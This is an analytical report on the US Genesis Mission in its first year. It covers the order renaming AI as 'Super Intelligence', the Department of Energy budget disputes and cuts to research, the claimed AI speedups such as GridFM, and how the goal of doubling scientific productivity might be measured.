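On 29 September 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*, which directs federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" or "AI" with "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in their writing. The White House described this change as the order's purpose.

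Trump had proposed the name at the United Nations a week earlier, arguing that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then asked his followers on Truth Social to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". "Super intelligence" won 65 percent of more than 50,000 votes, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026). Six technology leaders signed a page with Trump, which he posted online. Four of them represented Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia, which together pledged $1.5 billion to the mission nine days later.

 

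The order gives AI a new name but uses the definition from a 2020 law, as the law firm Wiley Rein explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026). That definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward goals that humans set. In a DOE announcement, "Super Intelligence" therefore includes the battery chemist's surrogate model, which only estimates how electrolytes conduct.

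The order does not change existing laws, regulations, contracts or grants. The Genesis Mission's founding order and the agreements that teams signed before the change still refer to AI, while newer announcements about the same projects refer to SI. Wiley Rein warns that federal language could diverge from the terms in state laws and international technical standards. Only Congress can replace the existing legal definition of AI. Trump gave Kratsios 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a legal definition of SI to Congress and recommend whether it should replace the AI definition.

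## The dispute over money, 2026

Company credits cannot pay salaries, so the mission depends mainly on the money Congress gives the Department of Energy (DOE). Congress gave the mission no separate account in its first year. The administration then asked for $1.2 billion for it while proposing to cut most other research at the department, and physicists complained that their grants were already paying for AI.

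### Fiscal year 2026: money from many accounts

Congress finished DOE's budget for fiscal year 2026 after the year had begun on 1 October 2025, and Trump signed it on 23 January 2026, two months after the order. It gave the Office of Science $8.25 billion, almost exactly the previous year's amount. Money that Congress redirected from the 2021 Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act brought the total to $8.4 billion, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Congress Cuts Dept. of Energy Dollars, Shifts IIJA Funding*.

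DOE had to assemble the mission's budget from several sources. The July 2025 budget law had already supplied $265 million for AI across the department. The Office of Science's computing program had $1.12 billion for 2026, but it must also run supercomputers and a network for scientists in every field. Six DOE offices, whose responsibilities range from basic science to nuclear waste cleanup, joined in the $293.76 million research competition, according to Stephenson's slides, *DOE Office of Nuclear Physics Report* (2026).

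The competition and the December 2025 awards together total a little over $600 million. Some of that money was for programs older than the mission, and some came from earlier years' appropriations, so the total is not an annual budget.

### The request for $1.2 billion

On 3 April 2026 the administration sent Congress its budget request for fiscal year 2027. It asked for $1.2 billion for DOE's Office of AI and Quantum, more than the whole computing program received in 2026. The department had created the office in late 2025, and the office was to coordinate the mission.

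The money was to support the Lux, Equinox and Solstice supercomputers, including their operation and improvements to the laboratories that house them, according to *DOE Proposes Boosts for Supercomputers, Cuts to Research* (Zhang, 2026). Some would go to quantum computing. The administration expected taxpayers to cover at least some of Solstice's cost, which partly answers Lockwood's question about who was paying for it.

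Congress had already appropriated the $1.2 billion in the 2021 infrastructure law for hydrogen hubs, regional projects to produce and use hydrogen as a fuel, but DOE had not yet committed it. Because the money was not new, the administration left it out of DOE's headline total. It could also be spent only once, and supercomputers need electricity and staff every year, so DOE would have had to find another source of funding for 2028.

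In the same request, the administration proposed cutting the Office of Science by $1.11 billion, or 13 percent. The table shows funding for its largest programs and for the new office, in billions of dollars. The figures come from the House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026).

| | 2026 | 2027 request | 2027 House bill |
|---|---|---|---|
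| Computing | 1.12 | 1.10 | 1.18 |
| Materials, chemistry and light sources | 2.68 | 2.15 | 2.78 |
| Biology and environment | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Fusion | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Particle physics | 1.24 | 1.12 | 1.26 |
| Nuclear physics | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| **Office of Science, total** | **8.25** | **7.14** | **8.53** |
| **Office of AI and Quantum** | **none** | **1.20** | **none** |

The cut and the new office's budget are so close in size that the money appears to have been moved from one to the other. The House committee's staff described the $1.2 billion as reallocated from the Office of Science. The Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development* (2026) instead traces it to the infrastructure law, which is the correct legal source. The difference may not matter much to scientists, since Gil's offices would together have had $8.38 billion, $116 million more than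 in 2026, with far more for computers and less for research.

Biology and environmental research would have lost more than half its budget. DOE planned to close a facility that measures clouds and other atmospheric conditions, and to cut environmental modeling by 76 percent. The remaining modelers would focus on "harnessing AI" and on the Genesis Mission. In computing, too, the department planned to combine several core research efforts, which it said would let it spend more on AI, quantum science and supercomputers. Fusion was the only science program whose research funding the administration wanted to increase, by 7 percent. It also wanted to cut the American contribution to ITER, the international fusion reactor in France, by 55 percent.

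The administration asked to increase nuclear weapons funding by $7.06 billion, over six times the cut it proposed for the Office of Science, so it was not trying to shrink DOE as a whole.

### What Congress did with the request

The House Appropriations Committee's bill gave the new AI office no money and raised the Office of Science's budget to $8.53 billion. The committee still listed the mission among the computing and AI efforts that would get more money, and its chairman, Tom Cole, praised the bill's support for the mission, according to FASEB's *Washington Update*. But the computing program's increase was $59 million, about a twentieth of what the administration had requested for the AI office.

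The committee may have objected to the source of the money more than to the mission, since it also left out a $3.5 billion transfer from the same law to coal, gas and other power plants that can run around the clock. But Congress had moved about $150 million of infrastructure money to the Office of Science for 2026, so it did not oppose such transfers in principle.

The Senate Appropriations Committee published its draft in November. According to Wilkinson, the committee also rejected the $1.2 billion and recommended a ceiling of about $467.8 million for mission-related work across three DOE offices. That is 39 percent of the request, but the figures are not directly comparable, because the $1.2 billion would have been added to the department's ordinary budget, while the ceiling limits how much of the three offices' money DOE may use for the mission. The ceiling would give Gil clearer permission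 to spend, and it would give other scientists some protection because DOE could not take more than that amount from those offices for AI.

Congress had not passed either version when the new fiscal year began on 1 October. DOE has since operated under a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that keeps spending at the 2026 level and expires on 11 December. The Senate committee's draft of the *Continuing Appropriations Act, 2027* (2026) funds activities "conducted in fiscal year 2026", so laboratories can continue existing work. But a stopgap is poorly suited to starting a $1.2 billion program that Congress has never funded.

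Lawmakers returned from their Thanksgiving break with less than two weeks to agree on a final budget or pass another stopgap to avoid a shutdown. Phase I teams in the research competition must apply for the larger Phase II awards by 17 December, six days after the current stopgap expires. They may have to write three-year plans without knowing how much DOE can spend in the first year.

Gil told Wilkinson in November that he had "no bigger priority" in his life than Congress. He had been demonstrating the platform to members of both parties and helping committees with technical questions. He said the mission was making good progress but needed more investment to reach the scale he wanted.

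### The nuclear physicists' complaint

Nuclear physicists made the most specific charge that the mission was being funded at the expense of other research. In March 2026 the leaders of the American Physical Society's Division of Nuclear Physics wrote to the members of Congress who oversee DOE's budget, then invited colleagues to sign the letter. It has 843 signatures.

Congress gave nuclear physics a record $866 million for 2026, 5 percent more than in 2025. But DOE told researchers to expect a cut of a third in most of their research budgets, according to the Division of Nuclear Physics' *Support for research in nuclear physics*. The division's leaders warned that this would end funding for over a third of university research groups. They said the likely causes were DOE's reading of an instruction from Congress to prioritize running the field's facilities, and "the lack of dedicated appropriations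 for the Genesis mission".

This kind of shift is possible because Congress sets a total for nuclear physics and leaves DOE considerable freedom to divide it. Suppose a program has $10 million for research and normally funds 20 groups at $500,000 each. If DOE reserves $2 million for AI projects in the same field, four groups lose their grants. Total funding for nuclear physics would be unchanged, but the four groups would reasonably say they had paid for the AI work. Some might recover some of the money by proposing an AI project.

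In June, Stephenson, who directs physics research in DOE's nuclear physics office, presented slides showing how the 2026 budget was divided. Operating the facilities took $481 million, research $210 million, and construction and other projects $175 million. The slides also list the Genesis Mission competition as one of only four funding opportunities for the field that year. Because DOE was paying for the competition partly from current-year funds, at least some of the 2026 money that could have supported other research went to AI. The slides do not show how much nuclear physics contributed.

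The mission is unlikely to account for the whole cut. The cut is $70 million, a third of $210 million, and equals almost a quarter of the money in a competition that six offices shared. Construction also puts heavy pressure on the field's budget, because DOE is building the Electron-Ion Collider at Brookhaven, which is estimated to cost $1.7 billion to $2.8 billion. Under the House bill for 2027, the field's total funding would rise slightly and the collider would get $200 million, but research funding would still fall by about $10 million.

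Some of the pressure on research also predates the mission. While Congress was working on the 2026 budget, the Energy Sciences Coalition, a group that lobbies for the Office of Science, said core research funding had fallen 8.4 percent in two years. It also said DOE's 28 research facilities had enough money for only 88 percent of their operations.

DOE was making other changes that worried physicists. In March it announced that it would merge its particle physics and nuclear physics divisions, but it gave few details when it published the new structure, as FYI reported. It also asked its scientific advisers how to "prioritize" the Office of Science's resources to speed up the use of AI, and how proposed new facilities would support the mission. These requests show that the department wanted the mission to influence spending well beyond the AI projects.

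In an interview published on 20 November, Gil disputed reports that his office was diverting research funds to the mission (Zhang 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). His comments to Wilkinson, published three days later, are consistent with that denial, because he asked Congress for additional money and did not argue for taking it from other fields. But he leads the offices for which the administration had proposed both the $1.2 billion and the cuts to research.

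Part of the disagreement may be over the word "diverting". The public figures do not show that DOE moved money out of a program against Congress's instructions. But DOE's own description of the competition supports the charge if "diverting" means spending research money on AI projects when it could have gone to other grants. DOE could settle the question of scale by publishing how much each program contributed and what that money would otherwise have supported.

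### Cuts at other agencies

The administration's main targets were science agencies other than the Office of Science. For 2027 it proposed cutting the National Science Foundation (NSF) by 54 percent, NASA's science programs by 47 percent, the National Institute of Standards and Technology by 28 percent and the National Institutes of Health by 10 percent, according to APS News' *Science Policy News from AIP* (2026). It requested nothing for the research arm of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration. The NSF cut alone would be more than $4 billion a year, over three times the request for DOE's AI office.

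These were requests, which Congress often ignores. The administration had sought a 14 percent cut to the Office of Science for 2026, and Congress instead gave the office a small increase. But congressional funding does not help scientists if agencies delay the grants. APS News reported in April that NSF and the National Institutes of Health were awarding grants even more slowly than in 2025, when agencies canceled thousands.

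The House science committee held a hearing on 22 July, the day the White House announced the agencies' $5 billion in commitments. Agarwal found the source of that money unclear. Lawmakers asked Kratsios about the nearly $1 billion in held-up NSF grants and about "very large discrepancies" between the spending planned for 2026 and what the foundation had allocated. According to Kovac, Kratsios said that NSF needed to be "more deliberative" about what it funded.

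They also questioned him about a rule proposed by the Office of Management and Budget that would let political appointees, instead of scientific reviewers, choose which proposals receive federal grants. Thousands of scientists, including several Nobel laureates, had opposed it. Kratsios replied that fewer grants were going to groundbreaking ideas and that NSF would still choose on merit. Conventional review can favor safe proposals, since one skeptical reviewer may block an unusual idea. Political appointees could fund more high-risk work, but they would usually know less about the science than reviewers do, and they could reject good proposals for political reasons.

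Federal records reported in October show that DOGE, the administration's cost-cutting team, initiated earlier grant terminations across the NSF and that the White House flagged awards to cut, according to FedScoop's *Records show White House, DOGE involvement in National Science Foundation grant terminations* (2026). The records concern terminations, so they do not explain the delayed grants that lawmakers had asked Kratsios about.

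Democrats said the administration's talk of a "golden age" of science masked this damage, Riddle (2026) reported in *Trump officials herald a 'golden age' of science* two days after the hearing. Kratsios had used the phrase in the title of a report to Trump, in which he urged the government to "fully fund and scale" the mission, according to the University of Washington. In the same report, he called for more support for individual scientists and less for established institutions. Both proposals are hard to reconcile with a budget that would cut NSF's funding by more than half, unless AI can make the remaining research far more productive.

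### Whether AI can make up for the cuts

The best argument for moving money to AI is that it could raise the return on every research dollar. After a 13 percent cut, the Office of Science would need 15 percent more research from each remaining dollar to match its previous output. If the mission met its goal of doubling productivity, output would be 74 percent higher despite the cut. Supporters can also argue that output per researcher and per dollar kept falling through years of rising budgets, so spending more on the same methods may not help much.

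In June, Gil told Nuwer (2026), in *Darío Gil*, that AI and quantum computers are new scientific instruments, comparable to telescopes and microscopes. A field that refuses to buy a much better instrument to protect existing grants can fall behind. Gil has also warned that the government doesn't have enough AI supercomputers, and said that "the only thing we don't have a luxury on is time", according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*.

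The required gains are much larger in the fields that would lose the most. A nuclear physics group that lost a third of its budget would need to get 50 percent more from each dollar to maintain its output. Biology and environmental research would have to more than double its productivity. The mission allows ten years to double productivity, but the cuts would take effect in one year.

Critics also argue that AI cannot replace much of the work under threat because AI depends on that work. Suppose the battery chemist's two technicians measure 20 electrolytes a week, and one in 20 is good. An AI model doubles the success rate, so the laboratory finds two good electrolytes a week instead of one. If the chemist pays for the model by dismissing a technician, the laboratory measures ten a week and finds one good electrolyte again. It also collects half as much new data for improving the model.

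The result would be different if a robot took over the measurements, which is a good reason to spend on automated laboratories. But the administration wanted the $1.2 billion mainly for supercomputers. Supercomputers could still be the right choice in fields that have plenty of data and too little computing power. For the battery chemist, a faster computer would mostly produce more untested electrolytes.

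The proposed closure of the atmospheric facility is an actual example of this problem. AI weather and climate models learn from measurements, and nobody can measure the clouds of 2027 later. The nuclear physicists made a similar point about people. They said they were excited about AI and wanted their facilities to run, but that the facilities "cannot run without us". University researchers design the experiments, cover many of the night shifts and train the students who will replace them. DOE can add computers within a year or two, but training a new physicist takes at least five years after college.

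Asad Ramzanali, chief of staff at the White House science office under President Biden, told Tech Policy Press that the mission should be one part of the federal research portfolio, not a substitute for other agencies' work. The Energy Sciences Coalition asked Congress for $9.5 billion for the Office of Science in 2027, arguing that the proposed cut contradicted the administration's own energy goals.

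The critics have the stronger case about cuts this large. DOE can test whether AI improves a field before it cuts the field's experiments, and Phase I of its competition is a sensible way to do so. But the administration asked for the cuts in April, three months before DOE chose any Phase I teams. Supporters are right that some older research should make way for better methods, but deciding which research requires comparing individual programs. The proposed cuts went far beyond the programs that AI has been shown to improve.

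### A mission without a law

Congress has not passed a law establishing the mission, so it still depends on Trump's executive order. His term ends on 20 January 2029, a little over three years into the ten-year plan, and the next president could revoke the order immediately. The closest earlier attempt at a legal basis was a 2024 Senate bill for FASST, the mission's Biden-era forerunner, which failed. Any bill the current Congress leaves unfinished will lapse in early January 2027.

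Revoking the order would end the annual reports to the president, Kratsios's role in coordinating other agencies, and the instruction that those agencies use the platform. It would not shut down Lux or automatically cancel research agreements. DOE could use its existing powers to continue much of the work under a different name, as it did with FASST. The bigger danger is a long pause in which specialists leave and nobody maintains the shared software and data.

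A law could give the mission a fixed term and require DOE to report to Congress. It could also fill gaps in the order, for instance by requiring safety tests for agents that control laboratory equipment. A later president could still neglect the work but could not repeal the law without Congress. Both parties have shown some interest. Ross, the Democrat who criticized the cuts, also welcomed the mission. Gil told Wilkinson that the mission could not reach its intended scale without Congress "making it their own".

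Even a law authorizing the money would not guarantee that Congress provides it. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 authorized about $15.6 billion for NSF in fiscal year 2024, but Congress appropriated about $9 billion for that year.

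## What the first year has produced, and the goal of doubling productivity

Gil's case to Congress for more money depends partly on the mission's first year. The Department of Energy (DOE) met some of its deadlines, and its scientists reported large speedups. But the speedup with the best published evidence comes from a project that began before the mission. DOE also has not yet defined its main goal, doubling the productivity of American research within a decade.

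### The deadlines

| Last date | Task | Public record by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 23 January | send Kratsios at least 20 challenges | DOE published 26 on 12 February; the date it sent them is not known |
| 22 February | expand the list | the White House announced 33 challenges on 22 July |
| 22 February | identify computers, storage and networks | completion not known |
| 24 March | identify the first data and models, and plan how to add more data | completion not known |
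| 22 July | review robotic laboratories | completion not known |
| 21 August | seek to demonstrate an initial operating capability | live tests by laboratory staff in April; a recorded video on 22 July |
| 24 November | send the president the first annual report | no public copy known |

DOE published the list on 12 February, as FYI noted the same day. The first deadline was for sending the list to Kratsios, so the publication date does not mean that DOE was late. The expanded list came out 150 days after the date in the order's timetable.

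The three tasks with no known result are inventories and plans, which DOE could have finished without announcing them. Some later decisions suggest progress. In October, for example, DOE announced $30 million over three years for four robotics test sites led by national laboratories, according to its *The Energy Department is Ushering in a Golden Age of American Science* (2026). The work on data is certainly unfinished, since Gil told Wilkinson in November that making old datasets ready for AI still required "a huge amount of effort".

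Gil had set himself a looser standard in January, when he promised working versions of the platform during 2026, with results "on an ongoing basis", according to FedScoop's *Energy official says agency will deliver Genesis Mission goals*. He largely kept that promise, although by late October university teams could use little more than the gateway to commercial AI models.

It is not known whether Wright has sent Trump the annual report. If DOE keeps it private, as the order allows, the public will not see the fullest account of the mission's results. According to the Federal Register, the report must cover "measurable scientific advances, publications, and prototype technologies", but it does not have to include a figure for research productivity.

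### From 20 years to two months

Gil's most striking example of a speedup concerns the Texas power grid. Brookhaven National Laboratory is building GridFM, an AI model that estimates how electricity flows through a network. Gil told Power Magazine about a planning study of a grid with 2,000 nodes, the points where lines, generators and customers connect. The study would cover more than 1,000 places to connect something new, 4,000 possible equipment failures and ten daily demand patterns in five-minute steps. With 288 steps in a day, that makes more than 11.5 billion combinations. Gil rounded this to 10 billion and said conventional methods would take 20 years. He expected GridFM to take two months, which is 120 times as fast.

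The two-month figure is a forecast, and the interview does not specify the computers behind either figure. The simulations are independent of one another, so a utility with 120 times as many computers could finish the study in two months using the conventional method. The AI model mainly helps by making such a large study much cheaper.

Brookhaven has since won a three-year, $14.2 million Phase II award to develop GridFM further. Brookhaven Lab says the aim is to simulate a billion scenarios in 24 hours, which would cut the Texas study to ten days.

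The published tests show a smaller gain. *GENCO* (Puech, Mazzonelli and colleagues, 2026) compares a surrogate model from the wider GridFM community, an international group that shares its software, with two conventional methods. The exact method starts with a guess at the voltages and corrects it until the power entering and leaving every node balances. The other is a quick approximation that leaves out voltage levels and part of the power flow. The table gives the speed of the smallest GENCO model relative to each method.

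| Nodes in the grid | Compared with the exact method | Compared with the quick approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.8 times as fast | 0.5 times as fast |
| 118 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| 500 | 2.1 | 0.4 |
| 2,000 | 28 | 0.5 |
| 10,000 | 29 | 0.6 |

The comparison was unusually fair to the conventional methods. Many earlier studies ran the AI on a powerful GPU and the conventional program on a single processor core, which exaggerates the AI's advantage. Puech and colleagues used a GPU and an 84-core processor of the same generation, and chose the fastest setup for each. They did not count the model's training time.

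At 28 times the speed, the 20-year Texas study would take about eight and a half months. Gil said GridFM could make power-flow calculations 100 times faster. He may have meant a different version of the model or a comparison with a slower conventional program, but he did not describe a test in the interview.

GENCO did better on the harder problem of finding the cheapest way to run a grid's generators. A mid-sized version was 15 to 81 times as fast as the exact method. In a separate test, the largest version's solutions were on average within 0.3 percent of the exact answer's cost on every grid.

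Its errors are a bigger concern than its speed. On the two largest grids, the power at a node was out of balance by about one megawatt on average, about the same as with the quick approximation. The worst errors were far larger, and in tests on a 118-node grid they often exceeded several times the average power at a node. Planners run these studies to find the rare failure that overloads a line, so a low average error is not enough. A model trained on the 118-node grid also did badly on a 500-node grid it had never seen.

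The researchers therefore recommend using GENCO alongside an exact program, according to Brookhaven Lab's *From Vision to Reality*. GENCO would calculate every case and flag the suspicious ones, and the exact program would recalculate those. This is sensible, but the recalculation reduces the speedup. If GENCO is 28 times as fast and flags 5 percent of the cases, the whole study runs only about 12 times as fast.

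The gain is even smaller if the exact program is still used for every case. *GridSFM* (2026), a paper on another grid model, reports tests in which the exact program started from an AI model's answer instead of a standard guess. On the generator problem, this usually made the program between one and four times as fast. Starting from the quick approximation, without AI, already made it 2.3 to 3.1 times as fast.

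The mission deserves only part of the credit for GENCO. IBM Research and its partners outlined the idea in late 2024, about a year before Trump signed the order, and IBM's scientists developed the solver. The Canadian utility Hydro-Québec guided the work and tested the solver on a year of data from its grid. DOE also contributed, since one of its offices partly funds GridFM and Hendrik Hamann of Brookhaven leads the GridFM community. The Phase II award could help turn the research into a tool that utilities use.

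### Fusion and the other speedups

The evidence for the other speedups is thinner.

| Work | Gain | Evidence | Link to the mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion simulations | thousands to tens of thousands of times as fast | Gil's description | older methods that the mission is expanding |
| Studies for connecting data centers to the grid | months or years cut to minutes | a talk at the July summit | builds on GridFM |
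| X-ray and neutron image analysis (SYNAPS-I) | months cut to minutes | demonstration in May 2026 | runs on the mission's cloud |
| Materials simulation, data collection and reporting at Argonne | weeks cut to days | Nvidia's description | joint project with Nvidia |
| Reactor design at Idaho | years cut to months | a prototype; the time saved is a prediction | announced in July 2025, before the mission |

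The fusion figures are plausible, because Gil told Power Magazine that some detailed fusion simulations take days, weeks or months. A surrogate 10,000 times as fast would cut a 30-day run to about four minutes. Gil did not name a program, machine or test, so outsiders can't check how accurate the fast answers are.

The figures also exclude the computing time needed to create the surrogate. Suppose a simulation takes ten hours and engineers run it 1,000 times to train a surrogate that is 10,000 times as fast. The training runs take 10,000 hours. Evaluating a million reactor designs with the surrogate takes another 1,000 hours, compared with ten million hours for the full simulations. Including the training runs, the speedup is about 900. If the engineers evaluated only 1,000 designs, the surrogate would save no computing time.

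Gil also cited work on controlling plasma by Google DeepMind and Commonwealth Fusion Systems, who announced their partnership in October 2025, a month before the order. The mission's own project with Commonwealth, a digital twin of the SPARC reactor, is still under construction. Gil hopes the twin will help SPARC, within weeks or months of starting up, release more energy than it takes to heat its plasma, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia says Genesis Mission has launched hundreds of projects* (2026). He contrasted this with Lawrence Livermore's laser fusion experiment, which reached energy gain nearly 20 years after that effort began. The comparison favors SPARC because Gil counted Livermore's time from the start of the effort but SPARC's only from when the machine switches on.

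The Idaho project also predates the mission. Power Magazine reported that the laboratory and Amazon announced it in July 2025 and had built a prototype by December.

The mission has no official list of peer-reviewed papers, although the annual report should include publications. DOE selected the first Phase I teams only in July, so they could hardly have done new experiments and got the results through peer review by December. Their lack of papers is therefore weak evidence about whether the mission will succeed.

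### Why a faster simulation can leave discovery no faster

The slowest steps also limit how much time a large speedup can save in grid connections. At the July summit, Hamann said simulation studies for connecting data centers took "months, sometimes years" and that AI could now do them in minutes, according to Brookhaven Lab's *Stony Brook AI Expert Highlights Grid Innovation at Genesis Mission Summit*.

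Suppose a developer needs four years to connect a data center: 12 months to correct the application, six for simulations, six for approvals and 24 to build the power lines. If AI cuts the simulations to minutes, the connection still takes three and a half years.

DOE is developing an agent to help developers find errors in their applications to connect new projects to the grid before they submit them. Gil told Power Magazine that 80 to 90 percent of these applications are deficient. Fixing them in advance could let the studies begin up to a year sooner. In the example, a year is twice the time that instant simulations would save.

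Speed also lets planners study possibilities they now ignore. Hamann said they analyze only a few of the billions of plausible conditions on the grid. A planner with a fast model might discover that a heat wave and two ordinary equipment failures would together black out a city. That could be far more useful than finishing the usual study early. To measure this benefit, DOE would have to count the dangerous cases that planners found and exact calculations confirmed.

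### What DOE means by doubling productivity

CSIS called the goal of doubling scientific productivity in ten years "audacious". Officials have described the goal in different ways. At the launch, the Department of Energy spoke of doubling the "productivity and impact" of American science and engineering. The department's *Genesis University Summit Breakout Summaries Report* (2026) leaves out impact and adds a promise to cut the time for critical discoveries from years to months. In June, Gil applied the goal to the country's "trillion dollar-a-year R&D engine", according to Nextgov's *Energy expects Genesis Mission will double R&D productivity in coming decade* (2026).

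Gil's version is by far the hardest to achieve. The Office of Science's $8.25 billion budget is less than 1 percent of the $1 trillion spent on American research and development, and companies pay for about three-quarters of that total. If the mission made everything the office funds ten times as productive and changed nothing else, national research output would rise by only about 7 percent. To double it, the mission would have to change how drug makers, chip designers and software companies work.

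Productivity is output divided by input, but DOE has not said how it will measure either, and it has not published a baseline for judging whether productivity has doubled. Gil has suggested other signs of success. In December 2025 he told Congress that one would be computing capacity. In June he gave priority to AI models designed for science. In his interview with Power Magazine, he said success would mean 50 to 100 breakthroughs comparable to AlphaFold within three to five years.

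AlphaFold is Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Gil pointed out that scientists had collected about 200,000 protein structures in 50 years, and that AlphaFold then predicted 200 million in two. Its creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, so even 50 comparable results would be extraordinary. People could at least count them if DOE first decided what qualifies. But few fields have an archive like the one AlphaFold learned from, so the mission would have to find or create dozens of such archives in a few years.

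The goal of doubling productivity in ten years requires growth of about 7.2 percent a year. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) measures research productivity as the growth rate that research produces divided by the number of researchers. By this measure, American research productivity has fallen by about 5 percent a year since the 1930s. If that decline continued for ten years, productivity would be at 60 percent of its starting level, so doubling it would require more than three times as much from each researcher as the trend predicts.

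A budget cut can make productivity appear to rise. If an agency cuts research spending by 10 percent and output stays the same, output per dollar rises by 11 percent (1 / 0.9 = 1.11). That equals about a year and a half of progress toward the goal, without any help from AI. On the same assumption, the 13 percent cut that the administration proposed for the Office of Science would equal two years of progress.

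A rise in output per dollar after a budget cut may not last. Papers published this year often come from experiments that agencies paid for several years ago, so output can stay steady for a while after a cut and fall later. DOE could account for this delay by reporting total output alongside output per dollar and comparing total output with spending from a few years earlier.

In October 2026, almost a year after setting the goal, DOE announced a "metascience" initiative to help reach it. Metascience is the study of how science works, so the initiative could supply the missing definition and baseline, though DOE's brief description promises neither. IFP wants Congress to require clear, concrete goals from the mission, which would put more pressure on DOE to choose a measure. It would be better to choose early, because officials who choose late in the decade will know which measures make the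 mission look successful.

### What studies of AI in science have found

The largest relevant study shows that whether productivity doubles could depend on how it is measured. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, analyzed 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. They used a language model to identify research that relied on AI and checked its classifications against experts' judgments. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who did not, received 4.84 times as many citations and became project leaders 1.37 years earlier.

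If DOE defined productivity as papers per scientist, AI users would already have more than met the goal. But the study does not show that AI caused the whole difference. Scientists who adopt new tools early may already have more money, larger teams or better students.

But the same study found that across science as a whole, the range of topics shrank by 4.63 percent with the adoption of AI, and scientists engaged with one another's work 22 percent less. This is probably because AI works best where data are plentiful, which draws researchers to the same well-studied problems. The chemist's model, for instance, will be most reliable for salts that other laboratories have measured many times, though the best electrolyte may contain one that nobody has tried.

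The mission could make this worse, because Gil favors problems in which models keep improving with more data. That is a good way to find projects that AI can speed up, but it may neglect fields that don't yet have large datasets. DOE's "Golden Ticket" pilot, another program announced in October, could help a little by giving reviewers more freedom to support risky, unconventional ideas. DOE could also reserve some of the mission's money for collecting the first large dataset in a neglected field.

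Chatbots have made paper counts an even worse measure of scientific productivity. *Scientific production in the era of large language models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) looked for signs of AI writing in about two million preprints, which are drafts posted before journal review, and compared scientists' output before and after they seemed to start using AI. Output rose by about a third on a site used mainly by physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists, and by more than half on sites for biology and social science. Polished writing also became a poor guide to quality. Some of the extra papers surely contain useful results, particularly those by scientists who struggle to write in English, but scientists can write papers faster without discovering more.

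Direct evidence from working laboratories would be better, but there is very little of it. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, a 2024 working paper by an MIT doctoral student, reported that researchers at a large company discovered 44 percent more materials with an AI tool, but in 2025 MIT said it had no confidence in the data and asked for the paper's withdrawal. The mission's Phase I teams could provide more evidence, since each must measure the advantage it gets from AI. Their results will be far more useful if DOE publishes the failures too.

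### What the mission adds to the companies' progress

AI companies also made large scientific advances in 2026 without the mission. On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the model was given about 4,000 problems, most of them with only a single prompt. The mission has reported nothing of comparable scale from its first year.

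Mathematics suits a company working alone because a model can find a proof, and a computer can often check it, without a laboratory or federal data. If a model suggested an electrolyte, someone would still have to mix it and cool it to −40 °C. The mission is therefore most likely to add something in projects such as SYNAPS-I that depend on DOE's own instruments, records or classified facilities.

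Gil estimated that about 75 percent of the tokens used by DOE's laboratories would have to come from open models hosted by outside providers to keep costs down, EconoTimes reported. The laboratories would adapt existing models with their own data and expertise rather than build leading ones from scratch. Better models from companies can therefore help the mission, but they also make its own contribution harder to identify, since companies may deserve most of the credit if American research becomes twice as productive by 2035.

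DOE has an unusually good opportunity to separate the two. Its research competition was so crowded that DOE must have rejected many teams that scored almost as well as the winners. Over the next five years, the metascience initiative could compare these teams with the winners that scored just above them. Independent experts would judge their discoveries without knowing which teams had won. The rejected teams can still buy commercial AI, so a difference between the groups would mostly reflect the money, data, computing time and laboratory access that DOE provided. To separate the effect of the money from the rest, DOE could give some rejected teams access to the platform without a grant.
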